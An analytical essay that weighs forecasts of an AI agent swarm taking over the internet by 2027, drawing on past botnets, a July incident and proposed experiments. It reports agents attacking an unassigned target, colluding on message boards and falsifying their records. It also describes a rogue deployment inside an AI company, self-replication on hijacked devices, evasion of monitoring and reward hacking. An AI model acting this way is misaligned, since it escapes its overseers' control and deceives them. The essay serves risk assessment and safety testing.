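People wrote programs that spread across the internet long before language models existed. The Morris worm infected several thousand computers in November 1988, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. It followed fixed routines for finding and entering other machines, and copied itself so often that many of them slowed to a halt. Administrators removed it within days.

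The Conficker worm appeared in late 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, partly through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed but for which many users had not installed the update. Security companies and internet authorities worked together to block the addresses from which it could receive instructions. Many machines remained infected for years, but the worm's makers lost much of their ability to use them. A program can therefore survive on many machines without anyone having effective control of them.

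In 2016, the Mirai malware took over devices such as routers and internet-connected cameras, eventually reaching hundreds of thousands of them. Engadget reports that criminals used it to flood Sony's PlayStation Network with traffic. The attack also hit Dyn, a company that helps computers find websites by name, and many users in the United States and Europe could not reach Amazon, GitHub, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter. Mirai caused this disruption without controlling those companies' servers.

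None of these programs could reason about an unfamiliar machine. A program can spread fast without much intelligence if many machines share the same weakness. But a program that relies on a few weaknesses stops spreading when it runs out of vulnerable machines, and people have to write new methods for it. Bailey told Engadget that Mirai already worked on several kinds of hardware, but that people had to adapt it to each new kind. AI could automate that work. He expects this to change the economics of attack and defence rather than make entirely new attacks possible.

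Nothing has ever controlled a large share of the internet for long. The Morris worm reached a large share, but only for a few days. Conficker lasted for years on a small share of machines. If 20 billion devices are now online, even a botnet of ten million would control only one in 2,000 of them.

AI agents might go further than this history suggests. Most criminals who build botnets want money, so they have reason to avoid disrupting the whole internet, which would attract attention and damage the services they profit from. Earlier programs also could not devise new methods as defenders blocked the old ones, but capable agents might. Defenders also have AI tools, however, and they can disconnect machines, cut off traffic and quarantine customers whose machines are infected. To keep control of the internet, a swarm would have to keep overcoming these measures across millions of separately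 managed networks.

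## The forecast of an internet-wide takeover within 6 to 12 months

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet as early as March 2027. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons why AI companies should slow down. He writes first that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second reason is the July attack on Hugging Face.

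### What Amodei claims

Amodei describes the July agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had assigned and sacrificed members for the group. The damage was small, but he believes a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe. Because capabilities are growing ever faster, he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm may be "capable of taking over the entire internet" through a persistent botnet, which could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He published the essay on September 12, 2026, so the window runs from March to September 2027.

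The forecast is about a capability. It assumes that rapid progress will continue and that future agents will be about as misaligned as those in July. The passage gives no probability for a takeover and doesn't discuss how defenders would respond. A reader can therefore accept it and still think a takeover unlikely, because

P(takeover) = P(a capable swarm exists) × P(it tries, if it exists) × P(it succeeds, if it tries).

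With invented values of 50%, 20% and 20% for the three factors, the chance of a takeover would be 2%. But if "capable" means able to defeat the defences of 2027, the first factor already includes much of the last, and the forecast is a considerably stronger claim.

Some press reports changed or omitted these conditions. Franzen's *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (2026) shortened the window to six months. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* cut the greater capabilities from Amodei's sentence, so that similar misalignment alone seemed enough for a catastrophe.

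In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This may be why he gave no probability for the botnet.

It is also unclear what "taking over" would involve. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, raises this question in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026). She considers control of the whole internet nearly impossible because it runs on so many separate networks and technologies. Great damage would require much less than that. In 2024, one faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, though nobody had taken control of the affected machines. Amodei's damage estimate is therefore easier to believe than his phrase "the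 entire internet", but it is still very high. Sony estimated that the 2016 Mirai attack cost it about $2.7 million in net revenue, according to Engadget, and about 74,000 losses of that size would add up to $200 billion.

### The case for the forecast

Amodei thinks the July agents already had the dangerous dispositions and lacked only greater ability. The modest harm in July is little reassurance if the next such group has the same dispositions and much better hacking skills. He also warns against treating the attack as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents have occurred at other companies, including his own.

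Two security executives think a swarm could do great harm without meeting Amodei's full description, though neither claimed that one could hold the entire internet. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could cause many billions of dollars in damage today because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, said that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption.

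An agent might also escape its developer's control without hijacking anyone's devices. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of new technologies, suggests that an agent could arrange to run on a cloud provider's computers, where its developer could no longer switch it off. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, he thinks it could then spread by hacking more hardware or finding money. Replication tests have shown agents doing only parts of this, under easy conditions.

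Amodei's essay said little about how a botnet would arise. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic's research post of October 12 appeared to be the first attempt to explain it. The post addressed two common objections, that AI models are too large to move around and that they could not find enough computing power. Anthropic answered that a model could be split across many cheap devices. It also suggested, but did not demonstrate, that later models might break into data centres for faster processors.

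Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests models for AI laboratories and governments, told Engadget that he would have expected to be really worried about self-replicating models around the summer of 2027. That is later than Anthropic's projection of the end of 2026 but within Amodei's window. Both dates are for models that can copy themselves between devices, which falls far short of taking over the internet.

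Amodei's argument is weakest in explaining why agents would attempt a takeover. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and they attacked Hugging Face because it seemed likely to help. A more capable group with the same aim might have done less damage, since it might have worked out that OpenAI's test did not check how agents obtained their flags. It would have had no obvious use for a worldwide botnet. Supporters of the forecast could plausibly reply that extra computing power helps with almost any difficult task, so capable agents might seize it whatever their goal. But the July agents are not known to have tried to move their own model elsewhere, even though many were running out of budget.

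### Cotra's assessment

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who investigated the July incident with Wijk and Greenblatt, published her personal view on Substack a few days after their report. The technology newsletter Platformer reports that her post helped start a new debate about whether lawmakers should do more to slow the development of advanced models.

Cotra had expected to find only a few agents that had escaped separately, or one agent that had started several subagents. She suspected that reports of agents leaving notes for one another were a garbled description of the summaries agents write when their context windows fill up. She had also assumed the agents were after the answer keys. Instead, the investigators found the main message board, another that had started five hours earlier, two more in the same package store, and at least two places on the open internet where agents exchanged messages.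 She was also surprised that the agents were willing to risk their own tasks for the group, and that they tried to falsify their records, which the investigators discovered on their second-to-last day.

She compared this with the typical publicly known reward hack of six months earlier, in which a single agent edited the tests it had to pass. Next to that, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route in which agents first take over the AI company itself. The figure is her impression of how far agents' behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not a probability of takeover.

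Cotra thinks another change of that size could lead agents to try very hard to maintain a rogue deployment, a hidden group of agents that keeps running inside the company without permission. She expects that the most advanced agents "will likely be capable of establishing such a rogue deployment in six months", or by about the end of February 2027. She finds it plausible that the group could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gain control as the company handed more work to AI. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on the same systems, which would let the agents seize power. She sets no date for these later steps, so she does not predict a takeover within six months.

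Cotra's scenario differs from Amodei's. A hidden group inside an AI company would already have powerful computers and good reason not to draw attention to itself by building a botnet. One forecast could therefore prove right and the other wrong.

Her comparison is a limited basis for prediction. It uses only two cases, a typical one from early 2026 and an extreme one from July. Some of the difference in scale came from OpenAI's decision to run tens of thousands of agents that shared a package store, so the difference doesn't reflect a change in the models alone. METR had found early in 2026 that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. Agents would have to get much better at this for the more serious form of her forecast to come true. However, she has studied the July agents' reasoning, which most people who commented on the incident have not seen.

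In November, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a more alarming forecast. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, if nothing slows development. Such a system could presumably build Amodei's botnet. But Christiano's figure is not an estimate for the botnet, which much weaker systems might be able to build.

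| Forecaster | What may become possible | By when | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers | Small models that replicate on their own | End of 2026 | Conditional on past improvement continuing |
| Cotra | A rogue deployment inside an AI company | About the end of February 2027 | "Likely" |
| Canal | Self-replicating models dangerous enough to worry him | Summer 2027 | Tentative; he thinks Anthropic may know better |
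| Amodei | A swarm that could take over the internet | March to September 2027 | A "worry", with no number |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | About November 2027 | One in three without a slowdown |

### Replies from security specialists

Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, objects that a swarm would be expensive to run. An ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices, but AI agents continually need a model and computing power, which Lee called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company that sells access to a model can watch for attacks and cut them off, and attackers who use an open-weight model must pay for the computers that run it.

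Anthropic's October research partly answers this, because nobody would have to pay for computers if a model ran on hijacked devices. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that Anthropic based its estimates of spread on Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, mostly television boxes. If a small model needed 15 such devices, as in the earlier example, two million could run about 133,000 copies. That would be a formidable botnet, but if the world has 20 billion connected devices, it would include only about one in 10,000 of them. Anthropic's researchers call their estimate rough because it relies on one kind of device and one past botnet.

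Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". He complained that people can invent endless scenarios if they don't have to explain how they would happen. This was a fair criticism of Amodei's passage in September. It became less fair in October, when Anthropic explained how a model might spread, but Anthropic has not shown how a swarm would keep control of the internet.

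Reactions to the October research were mixed, and not all of them addressed Amodei's date. Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity chief, said that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis, according to Geo News. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider AI models spreading by themselves, but warned against treating this as a prediction. She described the likelihood as "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Michael Bailey, the botnet researcher, told Engadget that a real AI botnet would more likely install a small program on each device and send it instructions from elsewhere. Defenders could attack the command channel of such a botnet.

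OpenAI also calls the July incident a warning, but its August report treats human attackers' use of agent collectives as the credible near-term threat. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, similarly said in an AFP report republished by ETV Bharat that the biggest current danger was people using AI to improve their attacks. The evidence for this view is more direct. Sabin reports that in the week before Amodei's essay, researchers at Google and Anthropic described several cases of state-backed and criminal hackers using swarms of agents.

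Human attackers would also make Amodei's assumption of misalignment unnecessary, because they could deliberately direct a capable swarm to take over the internet. A hostile government or a group seeking destruction would be more likely to do this than criminals who want money.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk quickly supported Amodei's essay. In the replies quoted in Financial Express's *‘We must slow the pace’*, both men endorse his call to slow down, but neither mentions the botnet or a date. The replies are therefore not evidence that either man accepts the forecast.

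### Interests and expertise

Amodei has inside knowledge of unreleased models, but he also has a stake in how AI is seen and regulated. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, whose agents are his main example. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a share offering, and a warning about AI can lead investors to think a company's products are powerful. Prominent people in the White House and Silicon Valley also accuse both companies of stoking fear to get rules that would protect them from smaller rivals. But the slowdown Amodei wants would restrict Anthropic too, and he has committed the company to accepting outside evaluators. Canal thinks it more likely that AI companies worry about one another's recklessness.

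Amodei trained as a biologist and has spent 12 years working on AI, so he knows more about the progress of models than about how networks respond to attack. Cotra's expertise is in assessing AI risk. Her employer, METR, could also gain influence from the forecasts, because Amodei names it as an example of the evaluators he wants inside AI companies.

The security specialists know more about defending networks, but few of them have seen unreleased models. Some of them have commercial interests too. Dhamani, Notch, Madduluri and Nelson work for companies that sell security products or services, and SANS sells training. Such companies can profit both from fear of new attacks and from confidence that their existing methods still work, so it is hard to say which way this would bias the specialists. Bailey, Ji and Chandrasekaran work at universities and have less obvious commercial interests. Bailey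 is also the closest to the subject, having co-written a study of Mirai that Anthropic cites in its research.

### How fast capabilities are growing

The best support for Amodei's view of progress comes from METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At those rates, six months would bring as much progress as about 8 to 18 months did before. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI's contribution to research. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

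Much of this evidence is private. Mowshowitz, who finds the results alarming, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with the Mythos models and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration is clear only when METR includes unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion that no bottleneck is apparent. A general measure of capability also does not establish how well agents could keep control of millions of machines while defenders tried to remove them.

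### How typical July was

Some specialists reject the idea that the July agents went rogue. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, said the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in sandboxes with extremely lax security, and that they communicated because training had rewarded it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, blamed negligence. He also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he knows the company better but is less independent of it.

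This explanation of the July attack fits much of the evidence about OpenAI's training and its shared package store. If it is right, better sandboxes and training could prevent a repeat. It is also partly consistent with OpenAI's description of the attack as an outlier. But Amodei's concern remains, because OpenAI did not set out to train agents to attack other companies, and another developer could encourage the same habits by accident. Poor isolation has also caused incidents at several organisations, so negligence may be common.

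Such incidents can stay hidden for months. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its own transcripts but missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. In August, it found a fourth incident in that set, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Known incidents are therefore a minimum, but most of them involve agents acting alone.

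Unplanned large-scale cooperation among agents is much rarer in the record. OpenAI disclosed another case, in which its agents used a public wiki as a message board, and AISI's test produced a smaller case with an Anthropic model. No other known case involved hundreds of agents joining an attack on an outside company. The evidence supports Amodei's assumption of "similar" misalignment well if it means a willingness to overreach, but much less if it means devotion to a group.

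### How fast defences improve

Amodei's forecast does not account for defenders, though in his November essay he expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools against dangerous ones. In October, Anthropic announced a programme to give suppliers of power and water systems its most advanced models and help from its engineers.

Its proposed defences against AI worms are older measures. Internet providers could warn customers whose devices are infected and restrict them to a short list of safe websites, as some did during the Mirai attacks. Governments could follow Britain in banning easily guessed default passwords. Bailey agrees that familiar steps such as updates, isolation and good passwords are the right response, and says even misbehaving agents will struggle against well-protected devices.

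Getting people to apply these measures within a year will be difficult. Chandrasekaran points out that security on devices such as thermostats and home cameras has always been very weak, and many owners never update them. Restricting the models will not help much. Anthropic saw some attackers move to open models after Claude's safeguards stopped them, and Canal says no one has found a robust way to prevent an open-weight model from acting as a worm.

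For now, defenders of ordinary networks may be faster than an AI worm. Anthropic expects a worm running on cheap devices to take days to copy itself, so internet providers could outpace it by isolating infected customers within hours, if they could recognise the infection. They would lose much of that advantage if the worm reached data centres, where it could run and copy itself much faster.

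## What evidence would test the forecast

Amodei's forecast, as worded, is almost impossible to prove wrong, because a capable swarm could exist without ever attempting a takeover. If September 2027 passes without an attempt, he could still have been right. A testable forecast needs to specify a number of machines, a length of time, an opponent, a limit on human help and a deadline.

| Element | Amodei's wording | A version someone could check |
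|---|---|---|
| Machines | "The entire internet" | At least 10 million devices in at least 1,000 separately managed networks |
| Duration | A persistent botnet | The devices carry out the agents' commands for 30 days in a row |
| Defence | Not stated | Owners, internet providers and hosting companies try to remove the agents throughout |
| Human help | Not stated | A person may give the first instruction, but no targets, tools or corrections |
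| Deadline | 6 to 12 months | September 12, 2027 |

These thresholds are arbitrary, and forecasters could set several. Ten million devices would be about five times the number Kimwolf infected, but still a tiny share of all devices online. To count, devices must carry out commands, because attackers can infect devices without being able to control them, as Conficker showed.

Researchers could run this test in a sealed simulation, since running it on the real internet would be irresponsible. They could measure how many machines the agents gain each day and how many the defenders recover. A botnet would have to grow by about 2.6% a day, after losses, to go from 1,000 machines to 10 million within a year. At 10% a day it would need 97 days, and at 1% about two and a half years. These figures assume that vulnerable machines never run out, so real growth would eventually slow.

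### What the trends give

Forecasters have no published measurements of those two rates, so they mostly extrapolate from the length of tasks that models can complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on hacking tasks when given 2.5 million tokens per task, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that such horizons were doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For software tasks in general, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4 to 4.2 months from METR's data. METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, and the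 new doubling time is 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, November 2026 (Faisal) | 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| METR's software tasks, earlier data (AISI) | 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| AISI's hacking tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
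| Lyptus's hacking tasks, since 2024 (The Decoder) | 5.7 months | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| AISI's hacking tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored well above both of AISI's trends. AISI could not tell whether these scores were the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If this task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about three working weeks in six months' time and about ten in a year.

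The trend could also steepen. METR's study of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz summarises, found that capabilities were already advancing about twice as fast as before. If a four-month doubling time fell to two months, task length would grow 8-fold in six months and 64-fold in a year.

Some evidence also suggests slower progress outside benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites OpenAI's data on real research work inside the company. The length of task its models could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. METR's November update also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, which requires judgement. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

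Running a botnet would involve both tasks with clear results and tasks that require judgment. An agent can check at once whether it has broken into a machine, and models have improved fastest at tasks like this. Judging whether defenders have noticed, or which machines to give up, is closer to the work where models still lag.

### From task length to machines held

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a single task, so it can't be converted into a number of machines. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Breaking into a million devices through the same flaw is likewise a short task repeated a million times. Mirai spread this way without any ability to plan. Even a model that can work through a ten-week project can spread only if there are vulnerable machines to break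 into.

Repeated attempts help with only some tasks. METR found that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. A thousand copies would almost certainly complete each task in the last group at least once, but might never complete the ones GPT-5 always failed. A swarm could therefore take over one type of device everywhere and make no progress on another.

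Keeping control of machines also requires much higher reliability than a 50% or 80% time horizon measures. If a botnet has a 98% chance of surviving each day's countermeasures, it has a 55% chance of lasting 30 days. If the daily chance is 99.9%, it has a 97% chance of lasting that long. METR (2026) estimated in January that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, more than its whole test contained. METR's tasks are also self-contained, and no opponent changes the conditions while an agent works.

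#### Why the longest measurements are unreliable

In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as ones it completes. METR (2026) reported in March that it had only about 230 tasks, the shortest taking one second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. A model that solves most of the longest tasks might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200.

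The uncertainty had become wide by the time METR measured Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). With a doubling time of four months, going from 5 to 66 hours takes about 15 months, so the uncertainty about this one model spans more time than Amodei's entire forecast period.

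AISI had reached a similar limit. Its hacking test has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI could estimate a time horizon only because it capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. For comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy, AISI's hardened simulated network, used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security.

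Cheating adds further uncertainty. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating. It isn't clear whether a forecast about botnets should count runs that involved cheating, because a run that METR rejects may still show skill at getting around restrictions.

METR's warning predates its November update, which added much longer tasks. These should make horizons of a working week easier to measure, but the problem remains. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also reports that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

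### The missing experiment

To find out whether working in a group makes overreach more likely, researchers would have to give the same model, tasks and total computing budget to isolated agents and to connected ones. The experiments published so far have not made this comparison for overreach, and better measurements of single agents would not replace it.

The agents would work in a sealed simulation that includes tempting targets outside their scope, such as a company with records of how the test works. Some tasks should be impossible, since impossible tasks led agents to turn to the message board in July. Researchers would repeat the comparison with groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with and without production safeguards. They would record how many agents leave their scope, how serious the violations are, how soon they start, and whether any agent alerts a person.

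Reading messages has to count towards the connected agents' budget, or they would get extra computation. Each agent should also have the same budget at every group size. OpenAI's agents tended to turn to worse methods the longer they worked, so if researchers divided a fixed total budget among more agents, larger groups could look safer only because each agent had less time.

The number of groups tested matters more than the number of agents, because agents in a group influence one another and copies tend to act alike. If agents attacked an outside system in 20% of isolated groups and 60% of connected ones, researchers would need about 23 groups of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rates were 20% and 30%, they would need about 290 of each.

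This would be expensive but affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price per agent, testing 23 isolated and 23 connected groups at each of the three sizes, both with and without safeguards, would cost about $17 million. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. Agents with budgets as large as July's could cost much more, but an AI company would pay less to run its own model.

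| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Connected agents leave their scope more often, and the gap widens with group size | A strong swarm effect |
| More violations in larger groups, but equally for isolated and connected agents | More attempts, with no swarm effect |
| A gap only when production safeguards are off | A swarm effect mostly confined to research conditions |
| No gap at any size | No large swarm effect for this model and these tasks |
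| Connected agents leave their scope less often | Warnings and objections outweigh bad examples |

To help explain any gap between isolated and connected agents, researchers could also give some isolated agents the technical findings from a connected group's board, but none of its requests, assignments or expressions of approval. If those agents attacked the company as often as connected ones, shared information would be enough to explain July's behaviour. If they attacked much less often, social influence would be the better explanation.

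OpenAI's internal research model would be the best one to test, but only OpenAI can provide it. Testing other models would still be useful, because a swarm effect that appeared in several companies' models would be unlikely to come from one company's training. One weakness of a simulation is that agents may behave differently if they recognise it.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose 1,000 independent agents run in such a test and none breaks out. If each had a probability p of breaking out, the chance of seeing no breakouts would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. This result therefore rules out higher rates with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 60 breakouts among 20,000 agents. To lower that limit to one breakout among 20,000, a developer would need about 60,000 runs without a breakout.

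The limit is higher when the agents are copies of a model, because their behavior is correlated. If the 1,000 agents ran in ten batches of 100, with a correlation of 0.1 within each batch, they would provide about as much information as 92 independent agents. The limit would rise to roughly 3%, or more than 600 breakouts among 20,000 agents. In the extreme case, a whole group counts as a single observation, so observing one group without a breach, even a group of 10,000 agents, can't rule out that 95% of such groups would have one.

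The limit rises further if some breakouts go undetected. If monitoring catches only half of all breakouts, the limit for 1,000 independent runs doubles to 0.6%. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. Developers should therefore measure how many deliberate test violations their monitoring catches before treating an absence of alerts as evidence.

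#### Incidents need the number of runs

A count of incidents is also hard to interpret without the number of runs. In AISI's July test, most of the unsanctioned actions came from a single agent, so the share of runs with such actions is more informative than the number of actions. Mythos 5 overreached in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The other five models' 44 clean runs are compatible with an overreach rate of up to 6.6%, so they are too few to show that those models were safer than Sol.

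The runs were not fully independent either, because agents in later runs reused credentials that an earlier agent had left, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. One early violation could therefore make later ones more likely.

The breach rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. According to TechFeed, Anthropic's three breaches occurred in six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. If only 600 of those runs had a route to the internet, the rate among them would be one in 100. Without knowing how many runs gave agents the opportunity for a breach, nobody can tell whether breaches were rare because the models were careful or because they were well contained.

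### A chain of probabilities

A takeover requires several steps, and each kind of evidence bears on only some of them. The table below uses invented values to show how the steps combine. Each value assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last column varies one step at a time and holds the others at their middle values.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Chance of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
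| A swarm with the necessary skills exists by September 2027 | 20% | 50% | 80% | 0.009–0.036% |
| It gets beyond its developer's control | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.008–0.045% |
| It tries to build a lasting botnet | 0.5% | 5% | 30% | 0.002–0.14% |
| The botnet reaches 10 million devices despite removals | 1% | 10% | 40% | 0.002–0.09% |
| It holds them for 30 days | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.008–0.045% |

The chance is about 0.02% (one in 4,400) with all the middle values, one in 10 million with all the low values, and about 3.5% with all the high values. Someone could defend almost any answer in that range by choosing the inputs, so the total is much less informative than the comparison between steps.

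The forecast depends most on whether a swarm tries to build a botnet, because the high estimate for that step is 60 times the low one. Whether the botnet outgrows its defenders matters second most, with a ratio of 40. Whether a skilled swarm exists matters least, with a ratio of four, yet trends in task length are mainly evidence about this step. Other inputs could change the order, but there is much less evidence about swarms' propensity to build botnets and about live defence than about skill, so the ranges for those two steps should be wide.

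If a human attacker directed the swarm to build the botnet, the chance that it tried might be close to 100%. With the other middle values unchanged, the overall probability would rise twentyfold, to 0.45%.

The most common mistake in such calculations is to estimate each step separately and multiply the results as if the steps were independent. Three of the steps are the existence of a skilled swarm, its spread, and its hold on the devices. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI progresses very fast, and that each of these steps has a 90% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each step then has an average chance of 26%, and multiplying the three averages gives 1.8%. The correct chance of all three is 14.7%, about eight times as high, because fast progress makes them all likely together.

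Dependence between the steps can also lower the estimate. The same progress that makes swarms very skilled may improve defenders' tools, which could make botnets harder to keep. A chain also covers only one route, so Cotra's hidden deployment inside an AI company, for example, would need a separate calculation.

### Who could supply the evidence

#### Exercises with live defenders

Government institutes are best placed to test whether agents can keep control of machines while people try to remove the agents. In April 2026, AISI said it planned simulations with defensive software and real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Zero Energy had one of these defenses, automated protection on its machines, but neither people nor AI systems responded to the attack.

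Help Net Security lists other conditions that made the task easier. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' security features, and a configuration error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

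A better exercise would give a professional team several weeks to find and remove the agents, and measure how long each foothold lasted. It would then repeat this on several networks with separate teams, since a botnet would face many defenders at once. Amodei's forecast would look much weaker if the agents lost nearly all their footholds within hours, and much stronger if they regained machines as fast as the teams cleaned them.

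Haigh expects open-weight models with hacking skills similar to Astra's to appear during 2027. Universities and security companies could then run such exercises without an AI company's permission, though attackers would have the same models.

#### Investigations after incidents

Investigations can show why agents acted as they did, which can help predict whether a future swarm would try to build a botnet. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, METR set out how such investigations should work. It wants independent researchers to lead or thoroughly review investigations of the most serious incidents.

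According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out what conditions and safeguards were in place at the time, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people, whether separate instances colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also asks whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

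Answering all of this could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that shorter investigations could publish basic facts first. Wijk and colleagues' work was closer to this shorter kind, as they spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. With access to the internal research model, they could also have put its agents in a simulation where building a botnet would help with their task, and counted how many tried.

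#### Incident reports

Companies would have to report the number of runs as well as the incidents. A useful report would state how many agents ran, for how long, with which safeguards and with what internet access. It would also cover near misses, as aviation reports do, because attempts that a sandbox stopped are also evidence of how agents tend to behave.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that companies may not report even the incidents they identify. It quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. Voluntary reporting can also make the most open companies look the most dangerous. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem, provided someone outside the company could check the records.

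#### Forecasts that someone can score

Amodei and his critics could each give a probability for the checkable version of his claim. But if no takeover happened by September 2027, that would be weak evidence of who had judged the risk better. It would favour a forecaster who gave a takeover a 2% chance over one who gave it 10% by a factor of only about 1.09, the ratio of 98% to 90%.

Forecasters could learn more from earlier and less extreme events, on which they are likely to disagree more:

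- By March 12, 2027, will a government institute report that agents kept administrator access to a simulated network for seven days against a staffed security team?
- By June 30, 2027, will a security company document a botnet of at least 100,000 devices in which AI agents chose the targets and developed new methods without human help?
- By September 12, 2027, will an independent investigation confirm that agents copied their own model to outside machines without anyone asking them to?

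Each question also needs a named judge and a standard of evidence. The judge should require records that connect agents to the affected systems, and should count a case with an unknown cause as unresolved. Nobody has published such records for the November outages.
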